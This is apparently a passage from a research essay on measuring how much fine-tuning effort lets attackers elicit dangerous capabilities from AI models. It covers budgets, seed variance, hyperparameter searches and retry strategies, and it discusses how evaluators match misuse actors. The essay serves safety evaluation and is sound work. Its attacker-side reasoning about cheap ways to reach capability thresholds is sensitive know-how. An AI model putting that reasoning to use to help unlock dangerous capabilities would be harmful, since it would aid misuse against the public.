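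The share of attackers who can bring B to 0.70 changes over time. If everyone's budget doubles in a year and budgets are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, the share rises from 20% to 30%. In the three-group example, it stays at 1% for about 16 months, until the middle group's budget reaches 2,512 examples, and then jumps to 10%. A flat share over the past year would therefore be weak evidence that it will stay flat over the next year.

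Developers already set safety margins in effective compute or in months, as Shah and colleagues describe, to allow for models becoming more capable between tests. Lead time here concerns attackers who become better equipped while the model stays the same. A developer with a hosted model needs to consider both kinds of change.

With regular retesting, a model has to stay out of an attacker's reach only until the next test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Microsoft commits to evaluate models again at least every six months, partly to keep up with progress in fine-tuning and tools. If budgets double yearly, they grow by a factor of 1.41 in six months, so an attacker with 500 examples today would have 707 by the next test. At a cut-off of 0.55, model B needs 720 and would remain just out of reach. If the weights are open, no later test can undo the decision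 to release them. Over five years of use, the same attacker's budget could grow to 16,000 examples, which is more than the largest budget anyone has tried on either model.

### What current rules ask for

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the most explicit public text on whose effort an evaluator should match. Independent experts drafted the code. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only this chapter.

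Under Appendix 3.2 of the chapter, signatories should at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk scenario. This is close to a fixed-budget test, but the appendix doesn't specify a budget, a cut-off, a rule for summarising a curve, or which actor to match when a scenario includes several. In the three-group example, B scores 0.25 if the evaluator matches the typical attacker and tests at 100 examples, but 0.85 if the evaluator matches the best-equipped attacker and tests at 10,000. The words "at least" support using the larger budget, though a developer could reply that the richest 1% belong in a separate scenario.

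The code's security provisions do give attackers a budget. They define outside non-state threats as groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That budget is for attacks on the developer, such as stealing the model. But a group that could spend so much on stealing a model could presumably spend something on fine-tuning it, so the definition would be a reasonable starting point for an elicitation budget.

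The code's rules on accepting risk require developers to leave safety margins for under-elicitation and other uncertainties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer could do this by requiring $T(c)$ to be some multiple of the attacker's budget. The overview says the Commission can take enforcement action from 2 August 2026, which may in time clarify how much elicitation is enough.

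By late 2025, developers had not published enough for an outsider to check this. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reports with Appendix 3.2 and found relevant material only for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It mostly lists numbers of attempts, such as 12 per exercise in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and 10 to 50 in Google DeepMind's. For machine-learning research tasks, Google DeepMind reported either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both come to about 32 hours, so this is a fixed budget for running the model, divided in two ways. Anthropic and OpenAI also used versions trained to be helpful without refusing. The comparison lists no fine-tuning budget for any of the eight developers.

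Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind define the aim of elicitation as finding the score a model can reach with about as much improvement as a motivated bad actor would make. They observe that more effort can always improve the score, so there's no clear stopping point. An evaluator could put in more quality-adjusted effort than any attacker would, but they think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of resources. They say the appropriate amount of effort "remains an open question".

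Their objection is weaker if the evaluator is measuring budget to threshold, because the search can stop as soon as the model reaches the cut-off. B's test at 0.60 would end at 1,000 examples. Only a model that keeps falling short has to be tested up to the attacker's limit or beyond, and in that case the developer wants to claim that the model is safe, which justifies the extra testing.

Among company policies, Microsoft's ties elicitation most directly to attackers' resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Microsoft and Anthropic 75% each on this criterion because both recognise the need to match realistic attackers and list some methods, though they give no figures. Five of the twelve companies scored zero. For Microsoft, it appears to have assessed the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). The 2026 version adds that outside experts inform Microsoft's risk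 models, which identify specific scenarios, threat actors and technical bottlenecks. That is much of what an evaluator would need to estimate an attacker budget distribution, but neither Microsoft nor Google DeepMind sets a budget or a summary rule. Magic's $1 million figure is a rare exception, as was Anthropic's 1% clause until 2024.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists full capability elicitation as a common element of companies' policies, meaning that companies intend not to underestimate what a model can do. Taken literally, this requires measuring the highest point of the curve at any budget, whereas the European code requires the height at the attacker's budget. If the only plausible attackers have 100 examples, Model B at a cut-off of 0.60 fails a policy that requires full elicitation but passes under the European code.

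## How variation between random seeds widens the uncertainty

Fine-tuning the same model twice with the same recipe and examples but different random seeds usually gives two different scores. The seed sets the order of the examples, the starting values of any parameters added for fine-tuning, and often dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. A measured curve is therefore one of many possible curves. If those curves vary widely, a verdict such as "Model B reaches 0.60 with 1,000 examples" may change when somebody repeats the test.

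### How far scores move between seeds

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They fine-tuned it three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a 1,000-question test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They had already spent weeks building five new training sets to improve the score, and the differences they had been interpreting were all smaller than the gap between these runs.

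The bad run also left out the required answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs, so part of the drop may be due to formatting. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three goes wrong like this, but one bad run in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. They are more careful about the standard deviation, for which they give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

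Variation can also be much smaller. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three runs on trivia questions that scored 52.2%, 52.2% and 52.0%, and four runs of a second method with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) compares methods on a 0.8-billion-parameter model. On one task, a method that trains an input image ranged from 68.4% to 83.2% over three seeds, while LoRA stayed within 1.6 points. An evaluator therefore can't assume that seed variation measured on one model, method or task applies to another.

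Even repeating a run with the same seed may not reproduce a result exactly. In *LODESTAR* (2026), a study of choosing between a language model's answers, doing so changed the average score by 0.0010. The standard deviation across three different seeds was 0.0054.

Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, give an example closer to an elicitation curve. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to pick the one true statement out of three about an image. With a single seed, more training examples seemed to help. They then retrained at every size with three new seeds:

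| Training examples | Error rate, original seed | Average error rate, three new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9% | 3.97% |
| 2,348 | 3.9% | 4.03% |
| 2,600 | 3.5% | 4.07% |
| 3,000 | 4.0% | 4.07% |

The improvement disappeared, but the original run with 3,000 examples had been interrupted and resumed, so the comparison was not clean. The result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a gentle slope near the cut-off from one run per budget. It is not evidence that curves are flat between 10 and 10,000 examples, because these sizes span less than a doubling of the data and three seeds could miss a small effect.

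Many evaluators have only one run at each budget. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

### Failed runs in BERT

Researchers studied seed variation closely in 2020, when they were fine-tuning models such as BERT, whose large version has 340 million parameters. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the large version 2,100 times across four tasks. They varied only the order of the data and the starting values of the last layer, which held 0.0006% of the parameters. The standard deviation across runs was 0.06 to 0.10 on the three tasks with 2,500 to 8,600 training examples, and 0.003 on the fourth, which had 67,000. The two sources of variation contributed about equally. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) found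 much the same with ten seeds for each source.

Some of the runs had failed, scoring about as well as a program that always gives the most common answer. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced such failures to vanishing gradients, a training signal too weak to change the lower layers. They corrected the size of the optimiser's early steps and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of three. Over 25 seeds, the standard deviation fell from 25.6 points to 1.8 on judging grammar and from 3.9 to 0.8 on recognising paraphrases.

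They also tested the common belief that small training sets cause the instability. With 1,000 examples and three passes, many more runs failed than with the full data. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full data, nearly all the extra instability went away. An elicitation curve with a fixed number of passes at every budget may therefore be noisiest at the smallest budgets because those runs have too few steps. More passes through the same examples could reduce that noise without new labels.

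A narrow spread doesn't prove that the runs worked. Under BERT's usual recipe, the standard deviation on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was only 4.5 points. But the average accuracy was 50.9%, below the 53% that always giving the most common answer would have scored.

Failed runs probably still happen. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, on 13 tasks with five seeds each. The spread across seeds, which they call a variance though their formula gives a standard deviation, ranged from 0.07 to 18.2 points. It was largest on a version of RTE, where the average score was 69.6%. I suspect that two of those five runs failed, because two scores of 47.3% and three of 84.5% would give that average and spread, and a model that always gives the less common answer scores 47%.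 Readers can't see such failures in "69.6 ± 18.2", which is a good reason to publish the score of every run.

### Runs and test questions

Seed variation comes on top of the sampling error of a finite test. A model may do better or worse than it deserves because of which questions the test happens to contain. More questions reduce that error, and more runs reduce the seed error. If the two are independent, the standard error of an average over $R$ runs is

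$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{R}}.$$

Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error of a test the size of theirs at ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% interval, $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ is about 1.7. With $\sigma_{\text{seed}} = 4.4$, the standard error is 4.7 points for one run, 3.1 for three and 2.2 for ten, and no number of runs can bring it below 1.7. The 95% interval for a single run would therefore be about ±9 points, rather than the ±3.4 that sampling error alone gives.

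Hoque and Hossain found that, with the original seed, going from 2,000 to 2,348 examples cut the error rate by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.0. The gain vanished with new seeds. The interval had excluded zero, but it reflected only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), on speech models, makes the same distinction and suggests, as a rule of thumb, taking a difference between two single runs seriously only if it is at least 2.77 seed standard deviations, or 12 points when the standard deviation is 4.4 points. The factor is $1.96\sqrt{2}$ because both runs are noisy. The number of seeds needed to detect a given difference ranged from one to 94 across the paper's fairness measures, and the paper describes 94 as "more than anyone will train". Those estimates rest on only six runs. For the Greek model, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated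 that they would need about 11 seeds per version to detect a difference of 6.3 points reliably and about 40 for 3.2 points.

The seed spread measured on a fixed test is partly luck, because two equally good runs get different questions wrong. Hoque and Hossain's runs with different seeds disagreed on 16 to 32 of the 1,000 test items. If there are 24 items that only one of two equally good runs gets right, their scores will typically differ by about $\sqrt{24} \approx 5$ items, a standard deviation of 0.35 points per run. The measured spread within each training size was 0.12 to 0.38 points, so the runs at each size may all have been equally good, and a longer test might have shown less variation between them.

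### The same noise under each rule

Three runs as variable as those of the Greek model, on a test of that size, give a standard error of about 0.03. Suppose both invented models' scores have this standard error at every budget. If the cut-off is a fixed-budget score of 0.60 with 1,000 examples, Model B, whose true score is exactly 0.60, reaches it half the time, and Model A, whose true score is 0.58, reaches it about one time in four.

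The budget to threshold is affected unequally. An error in the score moves the crossing point sideways, and it moves further where the curve is flatter:

$$\text{SE}(\log_{10} T) \approx \frac{\text{SE}(s)}{\text{slope of the curve per tenfold increase in budget}}.$$

Around a score of 0.55, A gains 0.08 for each tenfold increase in examples and B gains 0.35. The standard error of $\log_{10} T$ is therefore about 0.38 for A and 0.09 for B. A change of one standard error multiplies or divides A's budget by 2.4 and B's by 1.2.

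The approximation assumes a straight line, and A's curve bends. Shifting each whole curve by two standard errors, or 0.06, gives these budgets for a cut-off of 0.55:

| | Curve 0.06 higher | Original curve | Curve 0.06 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 89 | 422 | not within 10,000 |
| Model B | 485 | 720 | 1,096 |

The lowered curve for A levels off at 0.54 and never reaches the cut-off, so A's interval has no upper end, although the formula would have put it at about 2,400 examples. If attackers' budgets are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, the share who can bring B to the cut-off is between 32% and 44%, while the share for A is between zero and 68%. An evaluator who published "422 examples" for A without an interval would give a false impression of precision.

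The area under the curve looks safer, but averaging roughly halves the noise only if the errors at different budgets are independent. If the whole curve shifts by 0.06, its average shifts by 0.06 too. Suppose the errors at each pair of the four budgets have correlation $\rho$. The standard error of the average on the logarithmic axis is then

$$0.03\sqrt{\rho + 0.28(1 - \rho)},$$

which is 0.016 for independent errors, 0.024 for a correlation of one-half and 0.03 for a correlation of one.

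Errors at different budgets are likely to be somewhat correlated, because evaluators usually reuse the same test questions at every budget and often build each training set by adding to the previous one. If the budget is measured in training steps, all the scores may come from successive checkpoints of one run. Dodge and colleagues found that the ranking of BERT runs partway through training was a good guide to their final ranking, so a run that starts badly tends to stay bad. New seeds and new questions at each budget would make the average score across budgets more precise but the curve more jagged. Reuse is better for checking whether the score is still rising, because shared errors cancel when the evaluator subtracts one score from another.

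### Average curves and average budgets

Averaging several runs' curves and then reading off $T$ can give a different result from averaging each run's $T$. If one run of Model B is 0.06 above the curve and another is 0.06 below, they reach 0.55 at 485 and 1,096 examples, an average of about 790. Their average curve is the original one, which crosses at 720. For Model A, the average curve crosses at 422 examples, but the average $T$ doesn't exist because one of the runs never crosses.

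An average curve can also have a shape that no single run has. Suppose four of five runs jump from 0.30 to 0.80, after 200, 300, 400 and 900 training steps, and the fifth has not jumped by step 10,000. The average curve rises in increments of 0.10 and looks like gradual progress. It first exceeds 0.55 when the third run jumps, at 400 steps, the median of the five crossing points. An evaluator who saw only this curve could not tell that one run in five had failed.

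### When the attacker can try again

Those five crossing points can also show what an attacker would have to spend. The median is 400 steps, but the plain mean is undefined. Vermetten, Bäck and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Dynamic Algorithm Selection for Numerical Black-Box Optimization*, treat a run that misses its target as having an infinite crossing time, and so can't take a plain mean either. Like Hansen and colleagues, they instead divide all the effort spent, including the effort of failed runs, by the number of successes:

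$$\frac{200 + 300 + 400 + 900 + 10{,}000}{4} = 2{,}950.$$

Hansen and colleagues call this the average runtime. It estimates the average number of steps needed to reach a success if somebody restarted with a new seed after every failure. The successful runs take 450 steps on average, and there is one failure for every four successes, which adds an average of 2,500 steps per success.

Most of that figure depends on when the evaluator gave up. Had the failed run continued to 20,000 steps without success, the average runtime would have been 5,450. Hansen and colleagues warn about this dependence, and add that a limit imposed only for the sake of the test may not reflect real performance. An attacker can choose a better stopping rule:

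| Stop every run after | Successes in five | Average runtime (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 1 | 1,000 |
| 300 steps | 2 | 700 |
| 400 steps | 3 | 567 |
| 900 steps | 4 | 675 |
| 10,000 steps | 4 | 2,950 |

Stopping at 400 steps loses the run that would have succeeded at 900, but each failed run uses fewer steps. If these five runs are typical, an attacker with 2,000 steps who makes one long run has an 80% chance of success. Five attempts of 400 steps raise the chance to about 99%, provided the attempts are independent. The table slightly overstates the attacker's chances, because the best stopping point comes from the same five runs used to judge it, and the attacker also needs a way to tell when a run has succeeded. I think a cautious evaluator should still report the retry rule that needs the fewest steps as well as the average run, since nothing prevents an attacker from using that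 rule.

Attackers can also stop runs that look unpromising and continue the rest. Dodge and colleagues simulated this with their BERT runs. On one task, with enough compute for 20 full runs, the best plan was to start 41, stop all but the best 11 after 30% of training, and finish those. This uses the same compute as 20 full runs, because $41 \times 0.3 + 11 \times 0.7 = 20$.

Choosing the best of many seeds can raise the score considerably. On RTE, the best of Dodge and colleagues' 625 runs reached 77.3%, about seven points above previously published results for the same model. Some of that gain is probably luck, because they chose the best run on the same 277 questions they used to score it. The rest is available to any attacker with enough compute, so an average over seeds understates the score a persistent attacker could get.

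Labelled examples are reusable, so adding up those used in failed runs would make no sense. Suppose the five crossing points were numbers of examples instead of steps. If a share $F(b)$ of runs reach the cut-off with $b$ examples, the chance that at least one of $R$ attempts does so is

$$1 - (1 - F(b))^R.$$

With 200 examples, one run in five succeeds, so ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. The attacker needs the compute for ten runs but only 200 labels, half the median. This assumes that the order of the data and the starting values cause the variation. If the attacker's 200 examples are poor, new seeds may not help. Hoque and Hossain kept the examples fixed when they changed the seed, so their runs don't measure that risk. An evaluator can measure it by training on several different sets of the same size.

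### What a handful of runs can prove

A bootstrap gives a rough interval when no simple formula is available. The evaluator draws five runs at random from the five measured ones, allowing repeats, recalculates the summary, and repeats this many times. For the median step count, the middle 80% of the recalculated values lie between 300 and 900 steps. The 95% interval extends from 200 to somewhere beyond 10,000 steps, because about 6% of the resampled sets contain the failed run at least three times, which makes it the median. The 95% interval for the average runtime is also wide, at about 280 to 15,550 steps.

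Hansen and colleagues instead use resampling to simulate individual users who restart after failures. They draw runs until one succeeds, then add up the effort. With no early stopping, 80% of simulated attackers in the example succeed on the first attempt and spend at most 900 steps, while the rest lose at least 10,000 steps on failed attempts. The average of 2,950 steps does not show this split. A published distribution would let readers see how many attackers succeed in few steps.

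Censored runs are harder to handle if they end at different budgets. Suppose the evaluator had run out of time and stopped the third run at 350 steps, just before it would have crossed at 400. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard tool from medical statistics, lets this run count for as long as it lasted. If $n_i$ runs are still going just before the crossing at budget $t_i$, and $d_i$ of them cross there, the estimated share that have not crossed by budget $t$ is

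$$\prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

When one of five runs crosses the threshold at 200 steps, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share that have not crossed falls to 0.8. One of the remaining four crosses at 300 steps, lowering the estimate to 0.6. Another run is then stopped before crossing, which leaves the estimate unchanged. One of the last two crosses at 900 steps, lowering it to 0.3. Counting the stopped run as never crossing would have given 0.4, and excluding it would have given 0.25. With so few runs, the standard error of the 0.3 estimate is about 0.24, so the choice of method matters less than the small number of runs. If all the runs that don't cross stop at the same budget, the Kaplan-Meier estimate at that budget equals the share of runs that did not cross.

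The method assumes that a run stopped early was just as likely to succeed as those that continued. An evaluator who stops runs because they look unpromising, as in the scheme of Dodge and colleagues, violates that assumption. The estimate then treats the abandoned runs as average, which makes the model look easier to elicit than it is.

A few successes are weaker evidence than people tend to expect. Hansen and colleagues point out that 4 successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from 0 in 15 at the 5% level. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, gives a two-sided probability of about 0.10. Five successes in 15 against none would be significant, with a probability of 0.04. With three seeds per model, even three successes for one model and none for the other give a probability of 0.10, so no result can reach the 5%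 level.

Variation between seeds matters most for a claim of safety. If none of $n$ runs reaches the cut-off, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of success per run is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This bound is 63% for three runs and 18% for 15. An attacker with an 18% chance on each attempt would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

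## How the choice of hyperparameters shifts the result

Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. They can move an elicitation curve much further than the seed does. Averaging over seeds estimates what a typical run gives, but averaging is the wrong way to deal with hyperparameters, because an attacker chooses a recipe (a set of hyperparameters) in the hope that it will work well. An average over 20 recipes describes an attacker who picks one at random and has to keep it, and it drops whenever the evaluator adds a bad recipe to the list.

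For a threshold decision, the relevant score is the best that any recipe reaches within the budget. If $R$ is the set of recipes the evaluator has tried, the best score found is

$$S_R(b) = \max_{r \in R} S_r(b).$$

Apart from noise, the best score among the hyperparameter settings tried is a lower bound on what the model can do, because trying another setting can raise it but never lower it. Running more seeds narrows the uncertainty in both directions, but the standard error does not include the possible gain from untried settings.

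Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that all the measures they compare depend on the learning algorithm and its hyperparameters. They recommend a standard algorithm for research benchmarks and suggest that future work might combine several, for example by switching between or weighting them. A standard algorithm makes sense for comparing representations, but attackers don't have to use it, so a threshold decision needs the highest result across algorithms and hyperparameters.

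### How a lower bound can limit risk

A lower bound on a model's ability is weak evidence of safety unless there is also an argument about the people who might misuse it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that if a red team (testers who play the attacker) is at least as capable as the real attackers, its best score is an upper bound on theirs. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably has more skilled members. The team can also read about the same new fine-tuning methods as the terrorists.

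Because the argument depends on comparing labour and skill, the number of training recipes tried is part of the evidence. A test that uses one default learning rate is weak evidence about an attacker who tries ten, even if the test had a large training budget.

Redwood Research doubts that any team could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, whose methods may improve radically after a model is tested. It proposes that developers forecast these improvements and repeat their tests as methods advance. Repeating the tests helps only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers.

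A thorough hyperparameter search covers only the method being tuned. Redwood Research points out that a model may do worse by imitating human demonstrations than by following strategies that suit it better. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did. If the training examples all show a human approach, every learning rate trains the model towards that approach. The search could then plateau below the performance that another method, such as reinforcement learning, would reach.

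### How far the settings move a score

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on 100,000 mathematics examples at 12 learning rates. They compared plain LoRA with several variants, including PiSSA, which gives the added parameters different starting values. These are some of the accuracies with a batch size of 64, each averaged over three runs:

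| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.002 | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| 0.0063 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Changing the learning rate moved LoRA's score by 20 points, while the standard deviation across seeds was below one point in every cell shown here. At the lowest of these rates PiSSA looks 50% better than LoRA, but at 0.00063 LoRA is ahead. With each method at its best rate, they are 0.2 points apart. Lee and colleagues also found that 46 of 64 earlier papers on LoRA methods presented results at a fixed learning rate, so an evaluator who copies a rate from the literature may be using one that nobody tuned.

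Results can change even within a narrow range of learning rates. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that LoRA on a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters averaged 66.2% at a learning rate of 0.00005, 77.6% at 0.0002 and 61.1% at 0.0005. The model would reach a 70% cut-off at 0.0002 but miss it at 0.0005, a rate only 2.5 times higher.

Full fine-tuning may be less sensitive than LoRA to the choice of learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) covers both methods in models that classify prompts by safety. The best learning rate for each method was a quarter of the one fixed in advance. Keeping the original rate lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2.

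The most reassuring results come from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), in which researchers at the AI company Baseten fine-tuned nine models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks. The best LoRA learning rate was about 0.001 at every size, and using it everywhere raised loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each case separately. In *One Rate Is Not Enough*, however, LoRA had already fallen to its lowest score at half that rate, so whether the default works seems to depend on the rest of the training setup. The Baseten training data were also unusually clean, because a model had revised each example until it passed the task's evaluation. A misuser with messier data might find the default less reliable.

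These results provide little evidence about how sensitive a model is to its hyperparameters at the left-hand end of an elicitation curve, where it has only 10 or 100 examples. Lee and colleagues used at least 15,000 examples in their main experiments, and O'Neill and colleagues used 5,000.

### Tuning once or at every budget

An evaluator can save work by tuning the recipe at one budget and reusing it at the others. The curve then reflects both the amount of data and how well the settings happen to suit each point. Suppose the scores given earlier for Model A came from separate tuning at each budget. Another evaluator tunes only at 10,000 examples, which costs A 0.10 at the two smallest budgets and nothing at the others, so the scores become 0.20, 0.40, 0.58 and 0.60. The three rules react differently:

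- the fixed-budget score at 10,000 examples stays at 0.60;
- the average on the logarithmic axis falls from 0.51 to 0.46;
- the budget to a cut-off of 0.45 rises from 56 examples to 190.

A change in batch size alone can make a learning rate unsuitable. A recipe built around batches of 128 needs smaller batches when there are only 10 examples, and the best learning rate changes as a result. For Gemma-3-1B with LoRA, Lee and colleagues found that the best rate was 0.0002 with batches of 16 and 0.0011 with batches of 128. Using the higher rate with batches of 16 gave 11.7% instead of 20.0%.

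The effect of the amount of data itself is less clear. Across the datasets of O'Neill and colleagues, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the best learning rate by a factor of about 1.5 for LoRA and 2.6 for full fine-tuning. If that held from 10 to 10,000 examples, the best rate would change by a factor of 3.5 for LoRA and 17 for full fine-tuning. But the datasets spanned only about a fivefold range, so this is a long extrapolation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which concerns training from scratch, reports that the best rate hardly depends on the amount of data. It also reports that the best number of passes increased with more data, whereas O'Neill and colleagues found that it stayed at about two as they added examples.

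*Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) tuned the learning rate separately for each training-set size, from 1,024 to 8,192 examples. It also cut the number of passes from 16 to 2 as the sets grew, so that every run had 1,024 steps. Evaluators could copy this design. Those who can't tune at every size could tune at the smallest and largest, then use the same settings in between if they work best at both.

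### Checkpoints or separate runs

Saving the model at intervals during one long run gives many points on the curve for the price of a single run. However, many recipes lower the learning rate as training proceeds, and a checkpoint from partway through has missed the small final steps. Under cosine decay, a common schedule, the rate after a fraction $f$ of the run is

$$\eta(f) = \eta_0\,\frac{1 + \cos(\pi f)}{2}.$$

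At step 1,000 of a 10,000-step run, the learning rate is still 98% of its starting value $\eta_0$. In a run planned for 1,000 steps, it would have fallen to zero by then.

An early checkpoint of a long run is therefore similar to a short run at a constant learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues compared constant rates with cosine decay on a model with 8 billion parameters. At the best rate, 0.001, cosine decay gave the lower loss in all six comparisons. The difference averaged 0.045 nats, which means that the model trained without decay gave correct tokens about 4% less probability. At 0.0003 the schedules were about equal, and at 0.0001 the constant rate was slightly better. This suggests that checkpoints understate what separate runs would reach when the learning rate is well chosen. At 0.003, the constant-rate runs became unstable and ended with losses 1.7 to 5.0 nats above those of their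 best checkpoints, so an evaluator who scored only the final model would have badly underestimated them.

In *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026), by contrast, cosine decay lowered LoRA's accuracy by about 5%, while a warm-up, which gradually raises the learning rate at the start of training, made little difference. The learning rate may have been too low for decay to help, as it may have been in O'Neill and colleagues' runs at 0.0001, but neither study tested this.

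Checkpoints have a further problem when the budget is measured in labelled examples. After the first pass, the model has trained on the whole set, so later checkpoints all belong at the largest budget. During the first pass, a checkpoint at 1,000 examples has been trained on each of them once, whereas a misuser with 1,000 labels could train on them several times. Separate runs avoid both problems, and for the four-point curve they take only 11% more example passes than one long run.

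### Who pays for the search

Suppose an evaluator tries four recipes on one model. Three of them reach the cut-off after 150, 600 and 2,000 training steps, and the fourth has not reached it by step 5,000. These invented results give different budgets for different attackers:

- one who knows the best recipe needs 150 steps;
- one who uses the third recipe as a default needs 2,000;
- one who tries the recipes in random order, and stops each after 600 steps, needs 775 on average.

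To get the last figure, note that two of the four recipes succeed within 600 steps. In a random order, an average of two-thirds of a failed run comes before the first success, and the successful run takes either 150 or 600 steps:

$$\frac{2}{3} \times 600 + \frac{150 + 600}{2} = 775.$$

An attacker who doesn't know when to stop can do better by running all four recipes side by side. The best one crosses the threshold at step 150, when the four runs have used $4 \times 150 = 600$ steps in total. In general, an attacker who doesn't know which of $K$ recipes is best needs at most $K$ times as many steps as one who does, provided the attacker can tell when a run has succeeded. If the best recipe sometimes fails, retrying with new seeds would add more steps.

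Whether to count the hyperparameter search depends on whether someone has already done it. Once someone publishes a recipe that works on a model, anyone who reads it can start from the 150-step figure. A default like the one O'Neill and colleagues recommend also lets attackers skip most of the search. For a new model or an unfamiliar method, 600 steps may be more realistic.

A hyperparameter search increases the compute used but not the number of labels needed. Trying 12 learning rates takes 12 times the compute of a single run, but every run can use the same labels. Lee and colleagues' mathematics results for plain LoRA on Gemma-3-1B, with the number of trained parameters held fixed, cover 12 learning rates, three batch sizes and three seeds, or 108 runs. If an evaluator did the same and reported only the winning run, the stated compute would be about 1% of the total. Evaluators should publish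 the compute for both the winning run and the full search. For the threshold decision, counting only the winning run is the cautious choice, because it gives the smallest budget.

### Choosing a recipe on the test questions

Each additional recipe is also another chance for a lucky score. Lee and colleagues allowed for up to 16 learning rates in a search. Suppose all 16 give a true score of 0.55, and the measured scores have independent errors with a standard error of 0.03. The highest measured score will be about 1.77 standard errors too high on average, or 0.60, so a search that didn't improve the true score would typically still bring the measured score to the cut-off. If every recipe is tested on the same questions, the errors are correlated. With a correlation of one-half, the highest score averages 0.59.

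This bias makes a model look more dangerous than it is, whereas missing a good recipe makes it look safer. An evaluator can't count on the two errors to cancel out, because a longer test reduces only the first.

As with the best score so far, the evaluator can remove the bias by choosing the recipe on one set of questions, the validation set, and reporting its score on another. But the evaluator may still choose the wrong recipe. With 20 validation questions and scores near 0.5, the standard error is 0.11, which is too large to distinguish most recipes. A misuser with 100 labels has the same difficulty, and every label kept for validation leaves one fewer for training.

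Validation loss can help evaluators choose a recipe for a given model, because it reflects how much probability the model gave to each token of the answer. When O'Neill and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task with the same method, runs with lower loss generally received higher quality ratings from an AI judge, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The relationship did not hold across model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks, yet received lower ratings. Evaluators therefore shouldn't use loss to compare models from different families.

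*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) proposes replacing the separate validation set with prequential evaluation, the predict-then-train procedure behind description length. The recipe with the best predictions overall is selected, and all 100 labels are used for both training and validation. But the score is an area under the curve, so it can favour a recipe that learns quickly from the first 20 examples over one that is better after 100.

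### The upper edge of many recipes

Instead of searching for the best recipe, researchers can look at the results of many developers who each used their own. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected test scores for about 7,000 models, most of which had gone through some form of post-training. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of post-trained models don't exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve that can only rise with compute. If $u$ is a model's actual score minus the curve's prediction, the fit minimises a smoothed version of

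$$\ell(u) = \begin{cases} 0.98\,u & \text{if } u \ge 0,\\ -0.02\,u & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

The penalty for a prediction that is too low is 49 times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the curve towards the upper edge of the scores. At $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations of pre-training, this upper edge was 0.83 on a test of following instructions and 0.54 on hard mathematics problems.

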